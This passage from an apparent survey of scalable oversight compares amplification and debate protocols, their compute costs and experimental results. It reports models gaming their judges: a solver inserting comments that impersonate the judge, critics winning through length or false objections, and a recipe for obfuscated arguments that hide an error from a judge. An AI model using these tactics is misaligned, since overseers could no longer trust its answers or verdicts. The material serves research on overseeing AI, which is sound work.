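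The factor of two thus comes from reusing data on small problems, and a developer shouldn't assume it for a large language model. M must also practice on every kind of sub-question that H might ask, including many that no customer cares about, which raises N. Most importantly, somebody already knew how to divide these tasks, and the paper says that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can divide real ones.

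### Splitting work among people who see only fragments

The nonprofit Ought studied this with human participants. It called the idea factored cognition and described it as dividing difficult questions into small pieces for individual workers who don't know the big picture (Ought, 2018).

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a related experiment in which 103 programmers worked in ten-minute turns, each taking over the previous player's notes and code. They started 40 mathematical programming problems that one player could have solved alone in 20 to 90 minutes. After 48 hours of work, they had solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because of a one-line bug that nobody found in ten minutes. One participant recalled sometimes spending the entire turn reading what others had tried. Progress was easiest when an earlier player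 had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans warn that this was not a rigorous comparison. The players were inexperienced, few of them worked on each problem, and they worked in a chain instead of a tree. Still, dividing a problem does add time, because each additional worker has to read into it again.

Ought's later experiments divided tasks into trees of smaller ones. *What we do and why* (Ought, 2019) reports that the trees for any interesting task were extremely large, so the team began to divide the *evaluation* of answers instead. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between the answers of an honest and a malicious expert who had both read a whole music review. Each question the judge asked went to another judge, who faced the same choice. One of these trees also grew large, reaching 42 sub-questions and 195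 assignments for 22 people, and still had no answer after more than two months.

Ought (2020) then tried small, fixed trees. One expert made a claim about a movie review and supported it with sub-claims and quotations, a second expert added quotations against it, and each judge saw only one step. Over about 50 claims, accuracy was 55% with no evidence, 65% with one layer of evidence, and 69% with two. With two layers, the judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones, and each claim took about 32 judgments.

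Those figures are probably too favorable, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. Other rules reduced the two-layer accuracy to as little as 55%. The failures are more informative than the accuracy figures. In one review, the words "kids" and "brats" suggested that the characters were in high school. The rest of the text showed they were immature adults, but no short quotation could correct the impression. Some reviews conveyed an opinion only through the cumulative effect of a long paragraph, which a judge who sees one sentence will miss.

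A model in 2026 can read an entire movie review in one call, so those tasks no longer need dividing. But the short limits were meant to represent tasks too large for any one reader, and evidence spread thinly over the whole text may well be a problem again when the text is a million lines of code.

### The dispute over decomposition

In a 2018 critique, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI risk, doubted that people can divide hard tasks as thoroughly as imitative amplification requires. Christiano replied point by point.

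Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes without computing the full table of second derivatives. He imagined workers who each exist for one day, starting with only arithmetic and learning algebra by evening. It was hard to see how any number of them could invent the method. They might jointly carry out the steps of a program that discovers it, but the thinking would then happen in the program, and the workers' good intentions would not influence a plan that none of them understood.

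Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for an arbitrarily long time. He believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had only a short time to work. He proposed to settle the matter by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions, and testing those predictions.

One optimistic guess in a discussion of HCH was that ten levels of people, each given a day and allowed ten sub-questions, could start without calculus and work out general relativity. That is over a billion days of work, or about three million years. This would be practical for a developer only if distillation worked at nearly every level. The guess also depended on workers being able to pass on references to one another's work, which would reduce but not remove the relay experiment's reading-in problem.

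Yudkowsky's second objection was that copying a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, building a Go program that beats the old master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play scholars can't tell from his. He concluded that a developer would need an extremely powerful AI before amplification could begin. Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was implausible and wanted a scheme in which imperfect copies would be less competent but not dangerous.

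This objection now matters less for cost. Language models can write useful sub-questions and combine the answers, so a developer can run the loop without an exact copy of anyone. The objection still applies to safety, because an inexact copy may do things the person would not.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed how much slowdown would be tolerable. Yudkowsky had understood an earlier version of the scheme to need a million separate predictors, and both considered a millionfold slowdown hopeless. Yudkowsky would have accepted about 20 to 1, but Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". Multiplying the compute for one stage of training by 11 keeps the overall increase below tenfold as long as pretraining remains a large part of the total, but the increase gets closer to tenfold as developers shift compute to later stages.

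Decomposition also has to be compared with letting one model think longer. Christiano and colleagues require only that a group of copies does better than a single copy. If ten copies together are 10% better, M can still learn from them, which is enough for the method to work, but another approach may get more from the same compute. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single models with teams on questions that require linking several facts. With equal budgets of reasoning tokens, the single models did better. However, such questions may be poorly suited to decomposition, since one model can hold all the material at once. It should be more useful when the material is too long for that.

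Even a sound way of dividing a task does not guarantee a reliable answer, because an argument may contain a flaw that nobody can find.

### Adding approval or reinforcement learning

In approval-based amplification, H uses the copies of M to score an answer instead of writing one for M to imitate. With ten sub-questions, one judged answer takes twelve calls: one to write it, ten to examine it and one to give the verdict. Reinforcement learning usually needs several attempts per question, and 16 attempts take 192 calls, compared with eleven for imitation.

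A reward model can remove most of this overhead. Christiano and colleagues expected many applications to learn a reward function from the amplified judge and train M against it. If the judge evaluates one answer in a hundred and the reward model scores them all, m falls to about 2.1. However, the reward model is another imperfect copy, and M may learn to exploit its mistakes.

Convincing but bad ideas are hardest to detect when they take a long time to fail. Hubinger points out that until then, approval may look better than it is. H could prevent this by first writing an answer alone and then scoring M's answer by how close it is to H's. In the limit this produces HCH again, so the developer gives up any good ideas that no person would have had. Writing an answer every time also raises h, the minutes of work per judgment.

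The two remaining variants let the system learn from outcomes. If the developer also rewards M for H's success in some environment, M can learn long-term strategies that imitation alone might not teach, and imitation provides guidance when rewards are rare. But each action requires a round of consultation. With ten sub-questions per action, a task of 50 actions takes 550 model calls, where an ordinary agent might need 50.

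If the developer phases out the reward toward the end and the two tasks are not closely related, M may lose what it learned from the reward. Hubinger's alternative is to keep the reward and limit how far M can depart from HCH, which could allow better performance but makes the result harder to predict.

The variant that trains a separate agent and later discards it requires at least the resources needed to train a competitive agent and run amplification combined. Hubinger likens the transfer from agent to M to ordinary distillation, which works fairly well, but M does not learn anything the agent does that H cannot predict even with help.

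### Similar methods in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods use parts of the loop, mainly to improve capability. The closest in form is *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), which defines a model that can pause its work, send a sub-question to a fresh copy of itself and continue when the answer comes back. In the follow-up, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each copy likewise reads only its own part of the work. This setup closely resembles Amp(M) with a model in place of H, but the finished system keeps making these calls, so the customer pays for the whole tree at every use.

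Other work trains a model to coordinate the calls, which is the role of H′ in the 2018 experiments. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on successful runs of a 480-billion-parameter model. The training produced substantial gains and took only 48 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, not counting the larger model's runs. But the teacher was a bigger model, whereas amplification has to get its better answers from copies of the student. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses artificial examples to train a model to hand tasks on to fresh copies of itself. A program supplies the copies' answers, so the developer saves compute by not running the tree during training, but needs tasks that a program can answer.

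*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) repeats the loop over several generations. Each model attempts planning problems, the researchers discard the plans that fail, and the next model trains on the rest. Planning ability improved considerably. The improvement comes from selecting successful attempts rather than from using sub-questions, so it depends on being able to check a plan.

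The distillation step has its most direct counterpart in work on teams of models. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model on the debates of several, so that the discussion uses compute during training and not at every use. *SMAGDi* (Aluru, Malik and Patankar, 2025) compressed a team of five models with 40 billion parameters in total into one model with 6 billion, which kept 88% of the team's accuracy on two sets of test questions. A loss of that size in every round would leave 53% of the accuracy after five rounds. Some of the loss is probably due to the student being smaller than the average team member. That part would not occur in amplification, because the student is the same size as each copy it learns from.

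## Debate: training two models to argue before a judge

Debate also uses copies of a model to help a judge, but it sets the copies against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that claim is true, a judge who could not check an answer alone can still reward the correct one, because an opponent gains by exposing the flaws in a wrong answer.

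### One training episode

Irving and colleagues give the example of deciding where to go on vacation. A training episode would go like this:

1. Two debaters, usually copies of the same model, receive the question.
2. Each states an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali.
3. They take turns making short statements. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks.
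4. The debate ends at a turn limit, or when one side sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and the training algorithm adjusts the model accordingly.

Because the reward is zero-sum, the debaters gain nothing by agreeing on a pleasant falsehood, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. They also have to stick to one line of argument. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. The judge therefore follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments and relies on the debaters to choose the path that matters.

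The finished model only needs to state an answer, so customers don't pay for debates. Training is more expensive for tasks with many actions, since Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate about each action.

### What an episode costs

Suppose d debaters each write an answer of g tokens. They then take t turns of s tokens each, and the judge is called j times, using v tokens per call. The compute multiplier is

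m = (d × g + t × s + j × v) / (d × g)

The calculation of m counts a debater's private reasoning as part of a turn, weights a smaller judge's tokens by their lower price, and excludes the cost of reading the transcript. In a hypothetical example, an answer takes 10,000 tokens, a turn takes 5,000 and a verdict takes 1,000. Two opposing answers, four turns and one verdict then give an m of about 2. In many recent experiments, only one debater answers and the other criticizes that answer. With one answer, four turns and one verdict, m is 3.1.

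Reinforcement learning also needs several attempts at each step of a debate. If a developer sampled 16 solutions, 16 critiques of each solution and 16 rebuttals to each critique, one question would take 16 + 256 + 4,096 = 4,368 model calls. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, avoids this by sampling several versions of only one step, chosen at random. The method generates the earlier steps once and continues each version to the end once. With 16 versions, this takes 48 calls if the chosen step is the solution, 33 if it is the critique and 18 if it is the rebuttal.

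Human judges would cost far more than the extra model calls. At the prices in the earlier example, a million answers with an m of 3.1 cost $62,000 in compute. If a person spent ten minutes judging each debate, at a dollar a minute, the judging would cost $10 million. Irving and colleagues therefore want a learned judge, a kind of reward model, to decide most debates. They expect it to need less data than the debaters, because they assume judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The developer can test the learned judge by having people judge some of the same debates. If people judge one debate in 200, the labor costs $50,000, close to the cost of the compute.

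### What ideal debaters could achieve

The hope that debate can produce very capable systems comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If a model can show it a solution to check, it can solve the problems in NP, and each further turn of debate lets it solve harder problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can solve the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

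A weak judge can use debate to settle a question that would take it far too long to work out, such as how many primes there are up to about a billion. One debater, Alice, states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. The other debater, Bob, says which half, and Alice divides that half in the same way. After 30 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and subtractions and check whether that number is prime.

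Cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. Suppose Alice claims that an astronomically large network can be colored with three colors so that no two linked points match. In an ordinary debate, she can make up each color when Bob asks for it and fit it to her earlier answers. In cross-examination, Bob questions separate copies of Alice that cannot hear each other's questions, so they have to follow one complete coloring to stay consistent. If no valid coloring exists, Bob can name two linked points for which they give the same color.

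Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Alice has to know every count of primes, or hold a coloring too large to write down, and Bob has to know where the error is. Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem suggests that a weak judge need not severely limit the performance debate can reach, but it doesn't estimate N, the number of debates needed to approach that limit. Debaters with limited computing power can also produce obfuscated arguments, a problem that later protocols such as prover-estimator debate are designed to reduce.

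### Whether a debate helps the judge

Most experiments don't train the debaters and test only whether a debate leads to better verdicts. An early exception was a small test by Irving and colleagues, in which two agents competed to convince a classifier that was given only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Studies of debate between language models usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. In 2024 Khan and colleagues compared the two on questions about short stories, using judges who could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. Judges answered more accurately with debate, and its advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. But a judge who hasn't read the story may benefit simply from seeing more quotations, so these results are weak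 evidence that debate can make up for a judge's weaker reasoning.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but this is a fairly weak comparison because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the judge couldn't see the source text, and helped a little or not at all on the other tasks.

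The same team also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a developer would use them. In this setup, a lone consultant convinced the judge as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when an opponent helps a judge that can see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. One copy of the debater proposed a solution. Another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with it and gave reasons, and the judge then ruled on the solution. They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which averages separate scores for identifying correct and incorrect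 solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the solution itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
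| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers only correct verdicts. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judge also tended to summarize the critic's remarks instead of checking them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues' summary of their work, describes a program that failed when its input was zero. The critic pointed this out, but the judge rejected the objection because it wrongly assumed the code contained a special case. In a successful debate, the critic gave a small input for which the program's answer was impossible, and the judge worked through it and changed its verdict.

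Most of the benefit came from catching wrong answers. In the three pairs that improved, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer incorrect solutions than under consultancy. In training, rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. The size of the gains is less certain. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because consultancy improved. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test in advance, with little effort, whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks what it is told.

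Two models may help a judge more by working out where they disagree than by debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 620 difficult questions, chosen because exactly one of two strong models was right. In debate, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific point on which they disagreed and could change their positions. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. Choosing between the two answers at random would have scored 50%.

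Other comparisons make disagreement resolution look less impressive. Judges who read two independent arguments were right 57.0% of the time, and the stronger model in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time before any discussion. The models ended up agreeing on at least 96% of questions, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. The method therefore depends heavily on the models correcting each other honestly. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models cooperate, and acknowledge that a dishonest model would be a problem for both methods.

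### One critique in place of a full debate

Elasky and colleagues also showed the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement, without the later speeches. In the pairs where debate helped, this worked as well as the full exchange, and the two versions led to the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. With the invented token counts from before, replacing four turns with one critique lowers m from 3.1 to 1.6, which cuts the compute beyond writing the answer by about 70%. A human judge would also have less to read, which lowers h, the minutes per judgment, and may save more money than the reduction in compute.

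Stopping after a single critique gives up most of the theoretical case for debate, however. The class of problems a judge can settle after one answer and one objection is only a step above NP, and complexity theorists believe it is much smaller than PSPACE. So far this loss seems mostly theoretical. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that changing the number of turns made little difference. Current debaters may not yet be able to use a long exchange, or the tasks may be too simple to need one. Elasky and colleagues tested only the accuracy of verdicts, so later speeches could still help in training.

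### Bias in human judges

A protocol that uses few resources is still a poor choice if people give the wrong verdicts. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants knew that the model was usually right. They saw its answer, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and then stated their confidence. Half also had research suggestions written by GPT-4.

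After the research, people trusted the model's answer more than before, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. The group with suggestions got 73% of the questions right and the group without them 74%. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, so people were no more accurate than the model they were checking. At 20 minutes per question, they did about 1,700 hours of research.

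The main experiment did not include debate. In a preliminary one with 192 participants and an older model, people who read one argument for each side scored 73%, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. Longer debates or expert judges might do better. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges had done better with any scalable oversight protocol than with a leading model that argued for its own answer.

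A learned judge trained on such verdicts would probably pick up the same bias, so collecting more verdicts would not solve the problem. Anthropic (2023) instead planned to train its judge on questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. This makes the training labels reliable, but the developer has to hope that what the judge learns carries over to questions nobody can answer yet.

### Debate as a training reward

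A model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so better verdicts on a fixed set of debates don't guarantee a better model. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. At each turn, the debater produced two alternative speeches, and the training favored the one that led the judge to be more confident in the debater's side.

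The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against earlier versions, up from 31% at the start, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar improvement. After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultant became more repetitive.

Rebuttal does not seem to explain the difference. Over all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading independent arguments for both sides. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates. The experimenters told each debater which answer to defend, so the study shows that debate training can help a judge, but not that it teaches a model to give better answers.

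In the Google DeepMind experiment, the team tested that directly by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic, another copy of the solver, received the remaining share. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

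At its best, the model trained by debate solved 74.7% of new problems. The same model reached 72.6% when trained without a critic and 77.3% when rewarded for correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The more important difference appeared later in training, when the model without a critic learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. It eventually did this in nearly every solution, and its accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key cannot see when this decline begins, so a method that keeps its peak accuracy is worth more than the two extra points suggest. Outcome-based training is cheaper and works better when there is an answer key.

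Debate roughly tripled the model calls, because half of the training went to the critic. If each step has 16 versions, a critique takes as much compute as a solution, and a verdict takes a tenth as much, then debate needs a total of 49 solutions and critiques, plus 256 verdicts, for every 16 solutions that train the solver. Training without a critic needs 16 solutions and 128 verdicts. This puts m at about 4.7 for debate and 1.8 without a critic. The team also had to reduce the learning rate, the size of each update, by a factor of four to keep training stable. If learning slowed in proportion, debate would need about ten times as much compute as ordinary AI feedback in this stage.

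A developer could save much of this by using a fixed critic, which would lower m to about 2.8. The evidence that this works is mixed. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested it in 2026, using best-of-n selection to imitate training. For each of 28 programming, logic and proof questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then selected the solutions that did best with the judge, either against an ordinary critique or against the most damaging ones. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but choosing stronger critiques brought no significant further gain. The debates cost about $500 per question, but real training would sample only a small part of each tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals.

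In preliminary tests at Google DeepMind, however, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. That evidence probably deserves more weight because it comes from actual training. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its own questions may have been too easy, or its selection too weak, for a stronger critic to matter.

Both studies found cases in which a rebuttal helped. When the DeepMind team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words, a third turn made training more stable and more accurate, but it didn't help with the normal judge. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, a rebuttal helped with programming and logic puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs, where giving the solver more tokens to think with worked better than adding a debate. A developer with a fairly capable judge therefore probably needs only one critique, but may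 need longer debates as the gap between judge and model grows.

Debate training also rewards a critic that wins by misleading the judge. In early runs, the DeepMind critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Requiring critiques to be 50 to 150 words long solved this but left less room to explain a subtle error. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while its critic learned to win with false objections.

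The judge may limit debate more than the critic does. A critic that the DeepMind team trained with access to the correct answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. It was much slower to learn to convince the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or rarely changed. A stronger critic would not remove that obstacle. The team expects judges to have even more trouble separating sound arguments from merely plausible ones on subjective questions, which have no answer key and are the main reason to use debate.

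## Obfuscated arguments and the limit they set on debate and amplification

The case for debate depends on an honest debater being able to point out the error in a false argument. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that there is a fatal error somewhere, but neither can find it. The honest debater therefore cannot show the judge the error, and even a judge who never makes a mistake can reward the dishonest debater.

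### Errors that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report running into the problem in 2020, when they tested debate with people in all the roles. The debaters argued for different answers to physics questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track or a ball on a string. Judges had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves.

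At first, dishonest debaters could get away with being vague or changing what their words meant, and the team changed the rules to prevent this. Debaters had to state separate claims, one of which the next round would examine. An opponent could also question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, which exposed shifting definitions. None of the new rules stopped obfuscated arguments, for which there is a general recipe:

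1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would help to support the answer, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend these two claims in the same way, and so on.

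A version in formal logic shows how small a part of such an argument can be false. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues for "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Splitting both again, with new statements of the same kind, gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

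Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number made by multiplying two large primes, and the debate is about whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which quickly shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. This debater then presents a lemma and argues that it implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is below X and none is above it.

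The honest debater knows that at least one of those claims is false, but not which one. A debater who could always tell could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times. Nobody knows how to do that, so the honest debater can only say that one of the claims must be wrong because the primality test is right. The dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and what follows from it.

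### What the judge sees

In both cases, the judge sees a long argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain an error. Every step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step is correct if it is obfuscated. In one honest physics argument, the debaters had around 30 claims after expanding less than half of the tree. Their largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96%. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% confident about such claims to favor the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

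Judges will reward false arguments if they trust long ones, and penalize true arguments if they don't. The factoring example is easier than most, because the honest debater could point out that checking a short proof is much easier than searching for factors. Failing to find an error in the proof is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find factors. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference.

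One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. An expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach makes things messy but be unable to justify this to a judge step by step.

The evidence comes from a small set of physics questions, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors. This evidence shows that people can build obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, but it does not show how often a model would learn to do so in training.

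### The limit for debaters with finite computing power

Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result and its extension to NEXP hold only for ideal debaters, who can always work out which subclaim is false. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that, in practice, a model's learned shortcuts would guide debaters to the right part of an enormous argument.

They concluded that this was too optimistic. If the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Problems in this class have proofs of polynomial length that a checker using random numbers can verify in polynomial time, with a small chance of error. In practice, the argument must be short enough to check with the computing power available in training, or robust enough that only many errors would overturn it. If it is short, the developer hardly needs a debate, because both sides can write out their whole arguments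 and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read every step.

Obfuscated arguments mainly limit performance, which weakens the case for Hubinger's rating of debate as strong in theory. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they can prove step by step to a layperson. A model may likewise learn from millions of examples to recognize a good answer without being able to give an argument that people can check. Debate can't reliably reward such an answer, whereas outcome-based reinforcement learning can if the result is easy to check.

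Amplification has the same weakness. Barnes explained that an obfuscated argument corresponds to dividing a question into sub-questions, some of which the model can't answer. If H asks one copy of M whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X and another whether it has one above X, both may say no, and H will falsely conclude that it has none. H can't always tell such a tree of sub-questions from a good one without expanding all of it.

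Distillation is meant to avoid that expansion, but it can do so only if H can trust the answers from the level below. A dishonest debater has a reason to search for a misleading way to divide the question, while amplification need not involve anyone searching for one.

### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader of the post suggested that the debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only if the arguments are short enough to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) develops a similar idea into a protocol with proofs. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning in a form a person could check. Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step.

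If checking the argument takes T steps, an honest debater's work grows only as T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T. Bob can find the error because he can see every step and predict how a person would judge it.

In exchange, Alice has to give up every shortcut a person could not follow. In a software project, she would have to document how and why each piece of code works. Suppose a program takes 10,000 tokens to write and its full justification has a million steps of 100 tokens each. The justification then has 100 million tokens, and m, the compute multiplier, is about 10,000 before Bob has read anything. At $2 per million tokens, the justification costs $200 per training answer. A person who spends one minute on the disputed step, at a dollar a minute, adds $1.

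Customers would also bear some of the cost because, unlike in the original method, the debate still takes place when the finished model is in use. No human judges take part, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

The number of human judgments is constant, but it may not be small. People often disagree, so in a more realistic version Alice predicts what share of them would agree with each step. If she excludes a study on caffeine and learning from a review because of a flaw, she might predict that three quarters of raters would see the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters and compares the result with her prediction.

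Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long argument. The proof therefore requires that if no prediction is off by more than some amount, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than K times that amount. To settle one objection, the judge takes 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples of human opinion, or about 20 million when K = 1. The constants in such proofs are usually far larger than necessary, and a computer-checked version of this proof uses different ones. But the number of samples still grows with the square of K, so an argument ten times as sensitive to errors needs a hundred times as many.

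When judgments are consistent, a human judge needs to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s logic gates can solve a problem, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of a debate about it, or about 23 bits for a million gates. This bound doesn't cover the debaters' computation, which remains the largest resource requirement.

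### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid writing out the whole argument. The debaters examine only one path through it, as in the original debate, but Bob no longer has to find the error. He only estimates how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
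2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into q subclaims that together determine whether it is true.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. If these imply that his previous estimate was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains.
4. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
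5. After d levels, a person judges one simple claim. If Alice named the direction of Bob's error correctly, she gains in proportion to its size.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the error again at the next level, he is off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who cannot find a bug but can see where one is likely and ask for more tests.

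However, a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims and all ten are true, he can insist that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Each estimate is only ten points too low, but together they let him reject a true conclusion with certainty.

Honest provers therefore need arguments that survive small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. If a conclusion requires ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that the conclusion depends on what most studies of a drug found, and two thirds of the studies support it. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4.

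This definition, published in July 2026, corrects one in an earlier preprint. The preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given others, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now among the authors found and fixed the error.

If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, she loses. The protocol rejects correct answers in this case to avoid accepting false ones, which improves safety but lowers performance.

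### Working out the cost

The main theorem guarantees that, whatever Alice's strategy, there is some Bob who can limit what she gains by lying to a small error η. A debate with this Bob takes at most on the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ / η²

calls to a model like Alice, where n is the length of the question in bits. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), so η has to be smaller than that, or lying could pay as well as honesty. For trained debaters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set η to ε/ρ^(d+1), which ensures that more than 1 − 5ε of the answers are correct. Substituting this gives

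q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ × ρ^(2d+2) / ε².

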